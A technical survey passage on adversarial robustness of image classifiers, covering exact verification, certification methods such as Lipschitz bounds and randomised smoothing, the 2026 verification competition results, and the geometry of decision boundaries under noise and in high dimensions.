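Setting a = 0 forces y = 0, and setting a = 1 forces y = z. Everything else in the network is linear, and the optimiser can minimise the size of the change directly. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear programme, which is much faster to solve and still gives a lower bound on that size. For the two-neuron network at size 0.15, this bound happens to be exact. In deeper networks it is usually too low, because looser constraints in one layer allow a wider range of inputs to the next.

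A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no switch, so tight bounds l and u greatly reduce the computation. One of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified, a classifier for MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), has 48,064 ReLUs. When no pixel could move by more than 0.1, an average of only 312 were undecided, meaning that their input could still take either sign. Training matters as well as size. Of two networks with the same design and 4,804 ReLUs each, but trained differently, one had 121 undecided neurons and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. When the researchers replaced l and u with a single symmetric bound, the faster network took 77 minutes per image.

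### Why exact answers are expensive

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who wrote the verifier Reluplex, proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but every known algorithm for deciding whether one exists takes exponential time in the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a benchmark of networks with one hidden layer, built from random logical formulas with up to 100 variables. Each network has a counterexample exactly when its formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on all networks could be used to solve all such formulas quickly.

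Approximating the minimal distance is also hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the minimal p = 1 distance to within a factor of 0.99 ln N, where N is the number of neurons. For 100,000 neurons, that factor is about 11. Both theorems concern the worst case, and four of the tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of the formula networks. Trained networks can be far easier, especially when most of their neurons are known in advance to be active or inactive.

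### Exact distances compared with attacks

The first exact measurements used very small networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST classifier with 24 neurons in each hidden layer. For each of ten images, they looked for the nearest input in each of the nine other classes, giving 90 tasks. The Carlini–Wagner attack supplied an upper bound on the minimum distance, and a binary search using Reluplex then narrowed the range containing that minimum to less than 0.001.

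For p = ∞, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 tasks. On those, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 and the mean true minimum was 0.038, a difference of about one grey level. On a second network, trained on adversarial examples, Reluplex finished 81 tasks, and the attack's mean distance was 0.211 against a true minimum of 0.193. The average gap was 11.6% on both networks. For p = 1, the gap was 6.3% on the second network, but only six tasks finished on the first. These averages exclude the tasks that timed out, where the gap may have been larger or smaller.

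Some individual gaps were 30% or 40%. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial input, as in the two-neuron example, and settled in a worse local minimum. Starting from random nearby points helped little. A small first step in the right direction was enough to avoid this, but finding that direction required knowing the exact answer.

Carlini and colleagues also used the exact distances to test a defence. On the 35 tasks that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the mean distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, although it shortened the distance in seven of them, by 12.8% on average. Attacks alone could not have established this increase, because gradient masking also makes them fail.

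Tjeng and colleagues then measured exact robust accuracy on all 10,000 MNIST test images. The table compares it with the estimate from PGD. Each row shows a separately trained network of the same design.

| Largest permitted change to a pixel | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% |

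At a permitted size of 0.1, the attack missed 27 vulnerable images out of 10,000, and at 0.4 it missed 976. It was most likely to miss images whose true distance was only slightly below the permitted size, where the set of successful changes is presumably small. Later attack ensembles are stronger than this version of PGD, so the last row is not a fair estimate of how many images they miss.

Lower bounds from fast, incomplete verifiers were further from the true distance than the attacks' estimates were. On 100 MNIST images, the best p = ∞ bound from the incomplete verifiers available at the time averaged less than half the true distance, even on small networks. These verifiers could not certify the safe perturbations whose size fell between the bound and the true distance.

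Exact distances for many images also show how robustness varies across inputs. Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn (2023), in *A Preliminary Study of Critical Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, studied the largest provably safe change for each input and reported that on MNIST classifiers these values follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms follow a bell curve). The whole robustness curve for correctly classified images then depends only on the median distance m and the standard deviation σ of the logarithms. The share of these images farther than ε from the boundary is Φ(ln(m/ε)/σ). With m = 0.03 and σ = 0.5, for example, 15% of the images would withstand changes of size 0.05. The mean distance would be 0.034, above the median, because a minority of images lie unusually far from the boundary. The pattern is harder to test on much larger networks, where exact distances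 are rarely available.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. The main track had 3,373 problems, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them. It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the cases that remain undecided. One of the older benchmarks has 186 problems about 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

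The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values, and α,β-CROWN proved every one. The difficulty of a proof depends much more on the permitted change, the training and the type of nonlinearity than on the number of parameters. Another benchmark used two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each and allowed changes of only one grey level, but α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 cases within 100 seconds each. The benchmark's designers had made it hard by removing the images that a quick method could certify and those that an attack could fool.

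Changes to a few pixels (p = 0) need a different kind of search, because the verifier must cover every choice of pixels as well as every new value. A 32 by 32 image has about nine trillion sets of five pixels. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes a branch-and-bound method that rules out large groups of these sets at once. With a 30-minute limit for most networks, the method verified 99.8% of candidate cases at three pixels and 86.6% at five. The largest network and the CIFAR-10 network were included only at three pixels, because larger searches took too much computation.

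A certificate is only as reliable as the program that produces it. On the transformer benchmark, a tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, 77 more than the competition's winner. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless someone produces a counterexample, and nobody did, so ACT received full marks. Either ACT has a much better method for transformers or some of its proofs are wrong. The organisers penalised it ten times on other benchmarks, for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. They also penalised α,β-CROWN once, on a benchmark designed to catch faulty verifiers by including counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find.

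Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the network runs in finite-precision arithmetic. As Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, a point extremely close to the boundary can change class depending on the software or the order of operations. The 2026 rules required every counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly, but did not penalise one whose output missed the required condition by 0.0001 or less.

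### Certificates from the slope of the scores

Another way to obtain a certificate is to limit how fast the scores can change. Let m(x) be the margin between the predicted class and some other class. Suppose that m never changes by more than L per unit of input change, measured in the p-norm. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of m. Then

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − L‖δ‖_p,

which stays positive as long as ‖δ‖_p < m(x)/L. Repeating this for every other class and taking the smallest ratio gives a lower bound on r_p(x). For a linear classifier, L is the dual norm of the weight difference, and the bound is the flat-boundary formula again.

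The Lipschitz constant L of a deep network is hard to compute, so the usual shortcut is to multiply the greatest stretch of each layer. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so only the linear layers contribute. The product is a valid upper bound on L, but it is too large when consecutive layers stretch different directions most. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might do the reverse. Each has a greatest stretch of 2, so the product is 4, yet together the two layers leave every positive input unchanged. If the bound overstates the stretch by a factor of two at each of ten layers, the certified distance is 1,024 times smaller than the exact value of L would give.

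The two-neuron network shows both this loss and a second one. For p = ∞, its first layer can stretch a change by 2 and its second by 3, so the product is 6 and the certificate is 0.4/6 = 0.067. The network's exact Lipschitz constant, its steepest slope anywhere, is only 4, which raises the certificate to 0.1. The second loss comes from applying that slope to the whole path from x. The slope is 2 before the fold and 4 beyond it, so the true distance is 0.175.

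Designers can reduce the first loss by building layers that preserve or shrink Euclidean distances. Each margin then has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2, so a margin of 1 certifies a distance of at least 0.71 with almost no computation. The restriction also limits which functions the network can learn.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers altogether. It turns any classifier into a new, smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the original most often gives to noisy copies of the input. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation s in every coordinate. To certify an image:

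1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify a large new batch, perhaps 100,000 copies, and count how often that class appears.
3. Use the count to compute a number p that the class's true probability exceeds with high confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the class with the certified Euclidean radius s·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, return no answer.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian function Φ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no larger radius can be guaranteed if only p is known about the classifier.

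In the two-class case the derivation is short. Let A be the set of inputs that the original classifier assigns to the top class, so that a noisy copy of x falls in A with probability p. Now move the centre of the noise by δ. Points that lie farther in the direction of δ become relatively more likely, and points behind become less likely. The set A that loses the most probability therefore consists of all the points behind some flat cut at right angles to δ. By the flat-boundary noise formula, a cut that leaves probability p behind it lies at distance s·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the probability of A is

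Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/s).

In the worst case, where A is a half-space, the probability left in A after the input shifts by δ exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < s·Φ⁻¹(p), where s is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and p is the probability of A before the shift. Any other shape of A would keep more probability, so the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within that radius. This also holds with more than two classes, because a class with probability above one half is more likely than all the others combined.

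If s = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, slightly more than the usual Euclidean budget for CIFAR-10. The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, one can claim only p = 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.95. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify. The method is also much weaker when a change is measured by its largest coordinate. A Euclidean radius of 0.58 guarantees safety only if no coordinate changes by more than 0.58/√3,072, or 2.7 grey levels.

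The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier and does not bound r_p(x) for the original network. The original network may misclassify inputs very close to x, in a region so thin that noisy copies of x almost never land there. Averaging over noise removes these errors from the smoothed classifier but not from the original network. Unlike a proof by branch and bound, the certificate can also be wrong, with a probability of one in a thousand per image at the confidence level used here.

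### Certified and attacked accuracy at the same size

One benchmark in the 2026 competition used image classifiers that its proposer had trained to be easy to certify and described as state of the art. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Each network's robust accuracy lies between the share of images certified and that share plus the share that timed out.

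| CIFAR-10 network and permitted change (p = ∞) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Timed out | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |

At 2/255 the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but because of the timeouts, it is unclear which is more robust. Certified accuracy has risen since the first exact measurements. Tjeng and colleagues' best figures on CIFAR-10 were 49.8% at 2/255 and 22.4% at 8/255.

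At 8/255, the highest certified accuracy in the table is 35.5%, while the best network in the previous section kept 67.8% under AutoAttack. Most of this gap must come from the difference between the two networks. Adversarial inputs that attacks miss and true statements that the verifier fails to prove can explain very little of it for the certified network, since the verifier left only 1.3% of the images undecided. Training a network so that a verifier can handle it greatly reduces its accuracy. The certified network misclassifies 43% of unaltered images, more than the 32% on which the other network fails under attack.

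No comparable proof gives a lower bound for the network with 67.8%. Its true robust accuracy may be close to that figure, as the small gaps on MNIST at 0.1 and the agreement between strong attacks suggest. It may also be some points lower, as happened on MNIST at 0.4. This network is the better choice for someone who needs resistance only to known attacks, but a guarantee against every possible change requires the less accurate one.

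## Sampling the boundary around real inputs

A network can classify an image correctly under heavy random noise even when its decision boundary is only a few grey levels from the image. Attacks and certificates concern the closest point on that boundary. Researchers study where the boundary lies in other directions by adding random noise to real images, following many chosen directions until the class changes, or collecting large numbers of inputs that a network puts in one class.

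### Why random directions miss a nearby boundary

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at Euclidean distance r from an image with n dimensions. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary and never meet it. Along the other half, a step typically moves only about 1/√n of its length straight toward the boundary. That fraction is about 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image, so these directions usually meet the boundary at a distance of 55r or more.

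Searching combinations of several random directions finds closer boundary points than searching a single one. If the boundary is flat and a change can be any linear combination of m random directions, the part of u that lies in their subspace has a length of about √(m/n), so the nearest boundary point in the subspace is about r√(n/m) away. For CIFAR-10, this distance is 7.8r with 50 random directions and 3.2r with 300, which is about a tenth of the input dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard studied the nearest errors in random subspaces in 2016.

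Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, bound the chance that noise crosses a flat boundary. If the noise is uniform in a ball of radius R around the image, with R at least r, that chance is at most

½ (1 − r²/R²)^(n/2).

For inputs with n = 3,072 dimensions, noise of up to twice the minimum distance has a probability below 10⁻¹⁹² of crossing the decision boundary. At ten times the minimum distance, the probability is at most one in ten million.

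The bound shrinks exponentially with n only if the length of the noise stays fixed. If each coordinate's noise instead has a fixed standard deviation s, the length grows as √n and the chance of crossing stays at Φ(−r/s).

### A model with accurate but vulnerable classifiers

Sutton and colleagues also built a model in which high accuracy, nearby errors and resistance to noise occur together. Each class's inputs come from a ball of radius 1, and the two balls' centres lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, each at distance ε from it. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat surface through its centre, so nearly every input is on the correct side of the boundary but only about ε from it.

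With uniform balls, ε = 0.05 and n = 3,072, the classifier errs on about 0.3% of inputs, yet a change of length 0.1 can fool it on at least 98.9% of them. Random noise from a ball of radius 0.5 raises the error rate only to about 0.7%. The inputs all lie at similar distances from the same flat boundary, so a change that moves one of them well across it usually moves the others across too.

The noise does reveal nearby errors if the classes have no gap between them. In a second version of the model, the inputs fill two half-balls whose flat faces meet at the boundary. A typical input is about 1/√n from the boundary, and noise of length R moves it towards or away from the boundary by about R/√n. Both distances shrink at the same rate as n grows, so noise of length 1 changes the class of about a quarter of the inputs in any high dimension. Noise fails to reveal nearby errors only when the distance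 to the boundary is large compared with 1/√n.

### Noise tests on trained networks

To test this on real images, Sutton and colleagues trained small networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. In the median pair, accuracy on test images was 95.8%, and a gradient attack succeeded on 90.0% of images. For each vulnerable image, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations drawn from balls whose radii were multiples of the attack's length.

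| Radius of the noise, relative to the attack | Images for which any of 2,000 random changes succeeded |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

On two ImageNet networks, where n = 150,528, the attack succeeded on 94% and 97% of images. Noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation succeeded on only 2.5% and 1.4% of those images.

Random changes are inefficient, but on CIFAR-10 they worked far more often than they would if the boundary were flat and at the distance the attack found. In that case, 2,000 trials at ten times that distance should succeed on at most 0.02% of images. The attack most likely overestimated the distance. An overestimate of 60% would account for the observed 40.57%, and simple attacks often overestimate it by more, as Rony and colleagues found with DeepFool. A boundary that bends towards the image would also raise the success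 rate.

Sutton and colleagues argue that defences based on random noise need exponentially many samples. This holds for methods that have to hit an adversarial example by chance. Randomised smoothing doesn't need that many samples, because it only has to count how often the most common class appears.

They also found that training with random noise barely reduced vulnerability on CIFAR-10 and greatly lowered accuracy. Ford and colleagues had found that training with Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness. On ImageNet, training with noise of s = 0.4 reduced their model's ordinary accuracy only slightly, from 75.9% to 74.2%. Both groups agree that adversarial training works better than noise training against small, deliberately chosen changes.

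### Predicting the nearest error from noise

Ford and colleagues used the flat-boundary noise formula in reverse, to predict the distance to the nearest error from the error rate under noise. For each test image, they found the noise level s at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be 2.33s away. They compared this prediction with the distance to the nearest error that PGD found, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained normally and with noise, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

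Most results were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther from the inputs than its noise results implied. Each point in the comparison was a median over 50 images, and the PGD search stopped at distance 1, so the agreement applies to typical images, not necessarily to every image.

Individual cases vary more:

- Around one CIFAR-10 image, noise with s = 0.05 caused errors in about 1.7% of copies. The formula predicts an error at 0.106, and PGD found one at 0.12.
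- Around another, noise with s = 0.04 turned 0.21% of copies into "frog". That rate implies a distance of 0.115, and the attack found 0.159. (Ford and colleagues print a prediction of 0.081, which would correspond to a rate of 2.1%.)
- For a photograph of a panda, noise with s = 0.08 produced "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of copies. The prediction was 0.246, and the attack reached that class at 0.189. It reached a different class, "indri", at 0.024.

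The panda shows that the error rate for one wrong class does not predict the distance to another.

Averaging misclassified noisy copies of an image helps explain why the flat model works. A typical noisy copy with s = 0.05 is 2.77 away from the original CIFAR-10 image. When Ford and colleagues averaged many misclassified copies, most of the noise cancelled out, and the average was only 0.33 away from the original but still misclassified. The noise in these copies had a common component that pointed towards the boundary.

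The formula fails for a boundary with a sharp corner. Suppose an error occurs only where the change exceeds 0.05 in each of ten perpendicular directions. The nearest error is then 0.05 × √10 = 0.158 away. Noise with s = 0.1 lands in this region about eight times in a million. It would cross a flat boundary at the same distance 5.7% of the time. Applying the flat-boundary formula to the lower rate gives a distance of 0.43, nearly three times the true distance.

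Testing noisy copies can also make an image seem closer to an error than it is. If a network errs only outside a large sphere around the image, many noisy copies fail even though no error is near the image itself. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that typical noisy copies have errors nearby, but not that the original does.

The formula fails for a real network trained on MNIST. Adversarial training made the network resist small changes to every pixel, but its accuracy in noise with s = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned to threshold its pixels, which makes its response far from linear.

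Measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise is a quick way to check a claimed defence. A defence that moved a roughly flat decision boundary farther from the inputs would improve this accuracy. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had only masked the gradient, and none improved accuracy in noise.

### Fifty directions around one image

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked for many separate directions in which the boundary is close. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which their networks classified correctly. For each image, the search ran as follows:

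1. Find the shortest change that alters the class and keeps every pixel within its range.
2. Find the shortest such change at right angles to all the earlier ones.
3. Repeat until there are 50 directions.
4. Choose 100 random mixtures of the directions found so far, and locate the boundary along each by bisection.

The search keeps pixels in range as part of the optimisation because clipping them afterwards would alter the angles between the directions. When Paiton and colleagues checked two earlier studies that had clipped their directions, they found no pair that was exactly perpendicular.

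The search found all 50 directions for every image. The table gives the share of the 100 images whose predicted class changes within a given Euclidean distance, along the first direction and along the tenth. These shares are calculated from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

| Length | Ordinary, 1st | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
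|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

For the ordinary network, the boundary is nearly as close along the tenth direction as along the first. Adversarial training pushes it several times farther away along both. Networks with a different architecture gave similar results, and the architecture affected the distance much less than the training method did.

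The boundary also stayed close between the chosen directions. In the random mixtures, the distance to it grew slowly and smoothly as the number of directions increased. For one image and the ordinary network, the average distance over mixtures of all 50 directions was 0.093. Some growth is inevitable because each new direction must satisfy one more constraint than the last, but the method does not force it to be slow.

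These averages leave out every mixture that hit the pixel limits before reaching the boundary, which was up to 60% of mixtures for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. Some of the omitted mixtures probably pointed away from the boundary, so the averages may make the boundary look closer than it is along a typical mixture.

Many mutually perpendicular directions can reach even a flat boundary, as long as their distances d₁, d₂ and so on keep the sum of (r/dᵢ)² at or below 1. Fifty directions could all reach it at 7.1r. A perfect greedy search would miss them, because its first direction would be u, and every direction perpendicular to u runs parallel to the boundary. But if the first change pointed slightly away from u and was therefore 15% too long, a second direction could reach the boundary at 2r. Finding 50 directions is therefore weak evidence that the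 boundary curves or that several boundaries meet. The short distance along the tenth direction is better evidence, provided that the first change was close to the true minimum.

Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results contradict both Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples are isolated and Yu and colleagues' 2019 proposal that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them. Greedy search supports part of this conclusion. Every change it finds alters the class, so a better search could only find the boundary closer to the input. An isolated point, or a spike along a single line, would not keep the boundary close across mixtures of 50 directions.

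But 50 directions are only 1.6% of the 3,072. An error region can be broad in 50 directions and extremely thin in the others, in which case random noise would almost never hit it. The data rule out isolated points, but not regions of very low probability or protrusions that are sharp in directions the search never explored.

The evidence from MNIST is also weaker. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images. With only six directions, 90% of the mixtures for the ordinary network left the pixel range before reaching the boundary.

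### How sharply the boundary bends

Curvature measures how far the boundary departs from a flat surface. Each boundary point has n − 1 perpendicular directions of bending, each with its own principal curvature. A curvature of 2 means the boundary bends like a circle of radius ½. Paiton and colleagues measured these values for 50 images and the first ten directions around each. Computing curvature requires second derivatives, so they used networks with a smooth activation function instead of ReLUs, which produce boundaries made of flat pieces.

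At every boundary point, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It curved much more strongly within the subspace the search had found than within random subspaces. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially close to the images.

These findings help reconcile a curved boundary with Ford and colleagues' results. Under Gaussian noise, curvature shifts the boundary by an average of about ½ns² times the mean of the principal curvatures. For s = 0.05 and n = 3,072, that is 3.8 times the mean. Strong bending in a few directions has little effect on the mean, and curvatures of opposite sign cancel. A boundary can therefore appear flat under random noise even if it bends sharply in the directions an attack would use. The mean must be very small for this to happen, since a mean of 0.0026 shifts the boundary by 0.01.

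Paiton and colleagues tested their curvature formula on spheres, where the true curvature is known, and it was correct to within rounding error. They also report errors for two earlier formulas. The average error of Poole and colleagues' formula is always exactly 1/n of the true curvature. One extra zero among n otherwise correct values would produce this error, so the formula is less faulty than the comparison suggests.

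### How much boundary a region contains

Two networks can have decision boundaries at the same distance from an image while one has much more boundary in the surrounding region. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimate the amount of boundary in that region. They call it a volume, although for inputs with three coordinates it would be a surface area.

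The method works because a thin band around a surface has a volume proportional to the surface's area. In a unit square, 2% of the area lies within 0.01 of a straight boundary of length 1, and about 6% lies within 0.01 of a winding boundary of length 3. In 3,072 dimensions, one can sample random points from a region and attack each with a very small perturbation. The share of points that change class estimates the share of the region that the band occupies.

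Burfitt and colleagues propose three regions to sample: the whole input space, the neighbourhood of the training data, and the neighbourhood of points near the boundary between training classes. They varied dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The more accurate convolutional networks had less decision boundary, but fully connected networks did not follow this pattern consistently.

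The band estimate shows how much boundary surrounds the data, which single distances cannot. However, it doesn't give the minimum distance for any particular image, and the main finding concerns ordinary accuracy rather than robustness. A network could have little boundary overall and still have some of it close to most photographs.

The estimate also depends on the attack. Burfitt and colleagues use a one-step method that shifts every coordinate by the same amount. If this misses a nearby boundary, the band looks too small. They found that in networks trained well past their best test performance, the gradient often came out as zero at points far from the boundary, and they advise using a different attack there. The boundary's orientation also matters. For changes limited in every coordinate, the flat-boundary formula implies that the band can be up to 55 times thicker in one orientation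 than in another. They use concentration of measure to argue that their estimate is still roughly proportional to the true area.

### Regions of high confidence

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) sample whole class regions instead of the surroundings of one image. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample the manifold for "cat", they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise the probability of "cat", clipping the pixels to their valid range, until the probability passes 90%. They repeat this from up to a million starting images.

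They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λᵢ along the samples' principal axes:

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If ten axes have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. A nearest-neighbour estimate instead compares each sample's distances to its two closest neighbours. In high dimensions, this estimate is too low unless the number of samples is enormous.

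| CIFAR-10 | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| High-confidence set of an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |

Salvatore and colleagues' headline comparison is 3,060 dimensions against 20, but these numbers come from different columns. Comparing within a column gives 3,060 against 10, or at least 500 against 20, and both gaps are still very large.

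They also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust networks had lower dimensions, down to a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks resembled a recognisable horse, dog or deer. The sets these few samples came from had participation ratios of 80 to 140 in one network and about 300 in another.

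### From dimension to nearness

Salvatore and colleagues explain adversarial examples by the size of these sets. They argue that if the "cat" set extends in almost all dimensions, it fills nearly all of image space, so every image must be close to it. But extending in many dimensions does not guarantee that a set is close to every image. The largest ball that fits inside the solid cube has radius 0.5 and the full 3,072 dimensions, but it occupies only about 10⁻⁴³⁹⁰ of the cube, and a random image is typically 15.5 away from it. The participation ratio does not reflect this, because shrinking a set a thousandfold leaves the ratio unchanged.

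Their toy model has the same weakness. It replaces the set by a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions and an effective radius R, and approximates the expected squared distance from a random point as

(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

With few dimensions, this squared distance is about 500. Salvatore and colleagues report about 50 for full-dimensional ellipsoids with large radii. Most of that reduction comes from the large radii, since the formula still gives 468 when d = 3,072 and R is only 1. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is less than a third of the typical distance between two random points but 14 times the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5. The model does not explain why attacks succeed at 0.1.

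The measured dimension also depends heavily on where the search begins. A million samples of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the value for the ordinary network. The same calculation for ImageNet-sized noise gives about 131,000, and Salvatore and colleagues report over 130,000. If a small adjustment is enough for the network to classify noise as a cat, the samples keep the spread of the original noise. In that case, the distance each sample had to move is the informative measurement.

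Salvatore and colleagues measured how far samples moved from their starting noise. The squared distance was close to zero for the sets with the highest dimension and about 600 for those with the lowest. Starting from photographs gave slightly shorter distances and the same ordering of networks. The high-confidence regions of ordinary networks are therefore close to most inputs. But the link with dimension partly follows from the method, because samples that barely move must keep the high dimension of the noise. The distances are also upper bounds. A squared distance of 600 is more than the 512 that typically separates two random images, so the search probably did not take a short route.

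Because of the 90% confidence threshold, some of the difference between networks may reflect confidence rather than the position of the decision boundary. Multiplying all the class scores by 10 greatly enlarges the high-confidence set without moving the boundary. Robust networks typically assign only 60–70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, so most of those photographs fall outside the sets that Salvatore and colleagues sampled. The 18 networks also differ in their training, and no experiment tested whether reducing the dimension alone improves robustness.

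Sampling covers only the directions and regions that the search reaches. An ordinary network often classifies real photographs with more than 95% confidence, so its high-confidence sets include such photographs, but the samples that started from noise still looked like noise. More samples from the same starting distribution would probably not reach the photographs either.

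## Isoperimetric theorems for spheres, Gaussian data and the solid cube

Isoperimetric theorems apply to every classifier, unlike attacks, certificates and sampling, which each describe one network at a time. However, the theorems require an exact assumption about how the inputs are distributed. The oldest isoperimetric theorem is that the circle has the shortest boundary of all plane shapes with a given area. The versions for classifiers replace area with the probability of a set of inputs, and boundary length with the probability of lying within a given distance of that set.

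The argument has four steps:

1. A classifier's error region has some probability, say 1%.
2. An isoperimetric theorem identifies, among all sets with a probability of 1%, the one with the smallest expansion (the set together with everything within a given distance of it).
3. A calculation gives the distance at which this smallest expansion covers half of all inputs. In high dimensions, that distance is short compared with the distance between typical inputs.
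4. The real error region expands at least as fast, so at least half of all inputs lie within that distance of an error.

This result holds however the classifier is designed or trained, and whatever the shape of its error region. Breaking the errors into scattered fragments or thin filaments can only bring them closer to typical inputs than the shape that keeps them farthest away.

### Gaussian data

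Suppose that every coordinate of an input is an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The sets that expand least are then half-spaces. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, credit the first proof to Sudakov and Tsirelson in 1974. If a set has probability Φ(a), its expansion by a Euclidean distance r has probability at least

Φ(a + r/s),

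and a half-space attains this value exactly.

A half-space with probability 1% is everything beyond a flat cut at distance 2.33s from the centre. Expanding it by r moves the cut r closer to the centre. At r = 2.33s, the cut passes through the centre and the expanded half-space covers half the data. At r = 4.65s, it covers 99%. A typical point is s√n from the centre, or 55.4s when n = 3,072. Half of all inputs therefore lie within 2.33s of an error, which is about 4% of a typical input's distance from the centre. For inputs the size of an ImageNet photograph (n = 150,528), the figure is 0.6%.

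Ford and colleagues' noise formula gives the same 2.33s, but only for a flat boundary near one image. The isoperimetric theorem covers boundaries of any shape, with a flat one as the best case, and its distance applies to typical data points.

### Two concentric spheres

Among sets of a given area on a sphere's surface, caps, the pieces sliced off by a flat cut, expand least. In three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of a sphere of radius 1 is a small patch around a pole, 1.37 from the equator along the surface. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a standard deviation of only 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap covering 1% therefore begins at a height of 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10, and a typical point, which lies near the equator, is only about 0.10 away from the cap.

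*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), later retitled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this prediction on trained networks. The inputs came from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task was to tell which sphere a point belonged to. Comparing the point's length with any number between 1 and 1.3 solves the task perfectly. An attack on a photograph can change its true label, but an attack that keeps a point on the same sphere cannot.

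The first network had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLUs and trained on 50 million points. It classified 10 million new points from each sphere without error. Gradient searches confined to the inner sphere nevertheless found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on it. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same training procedure produced networks in which the search found no errors.

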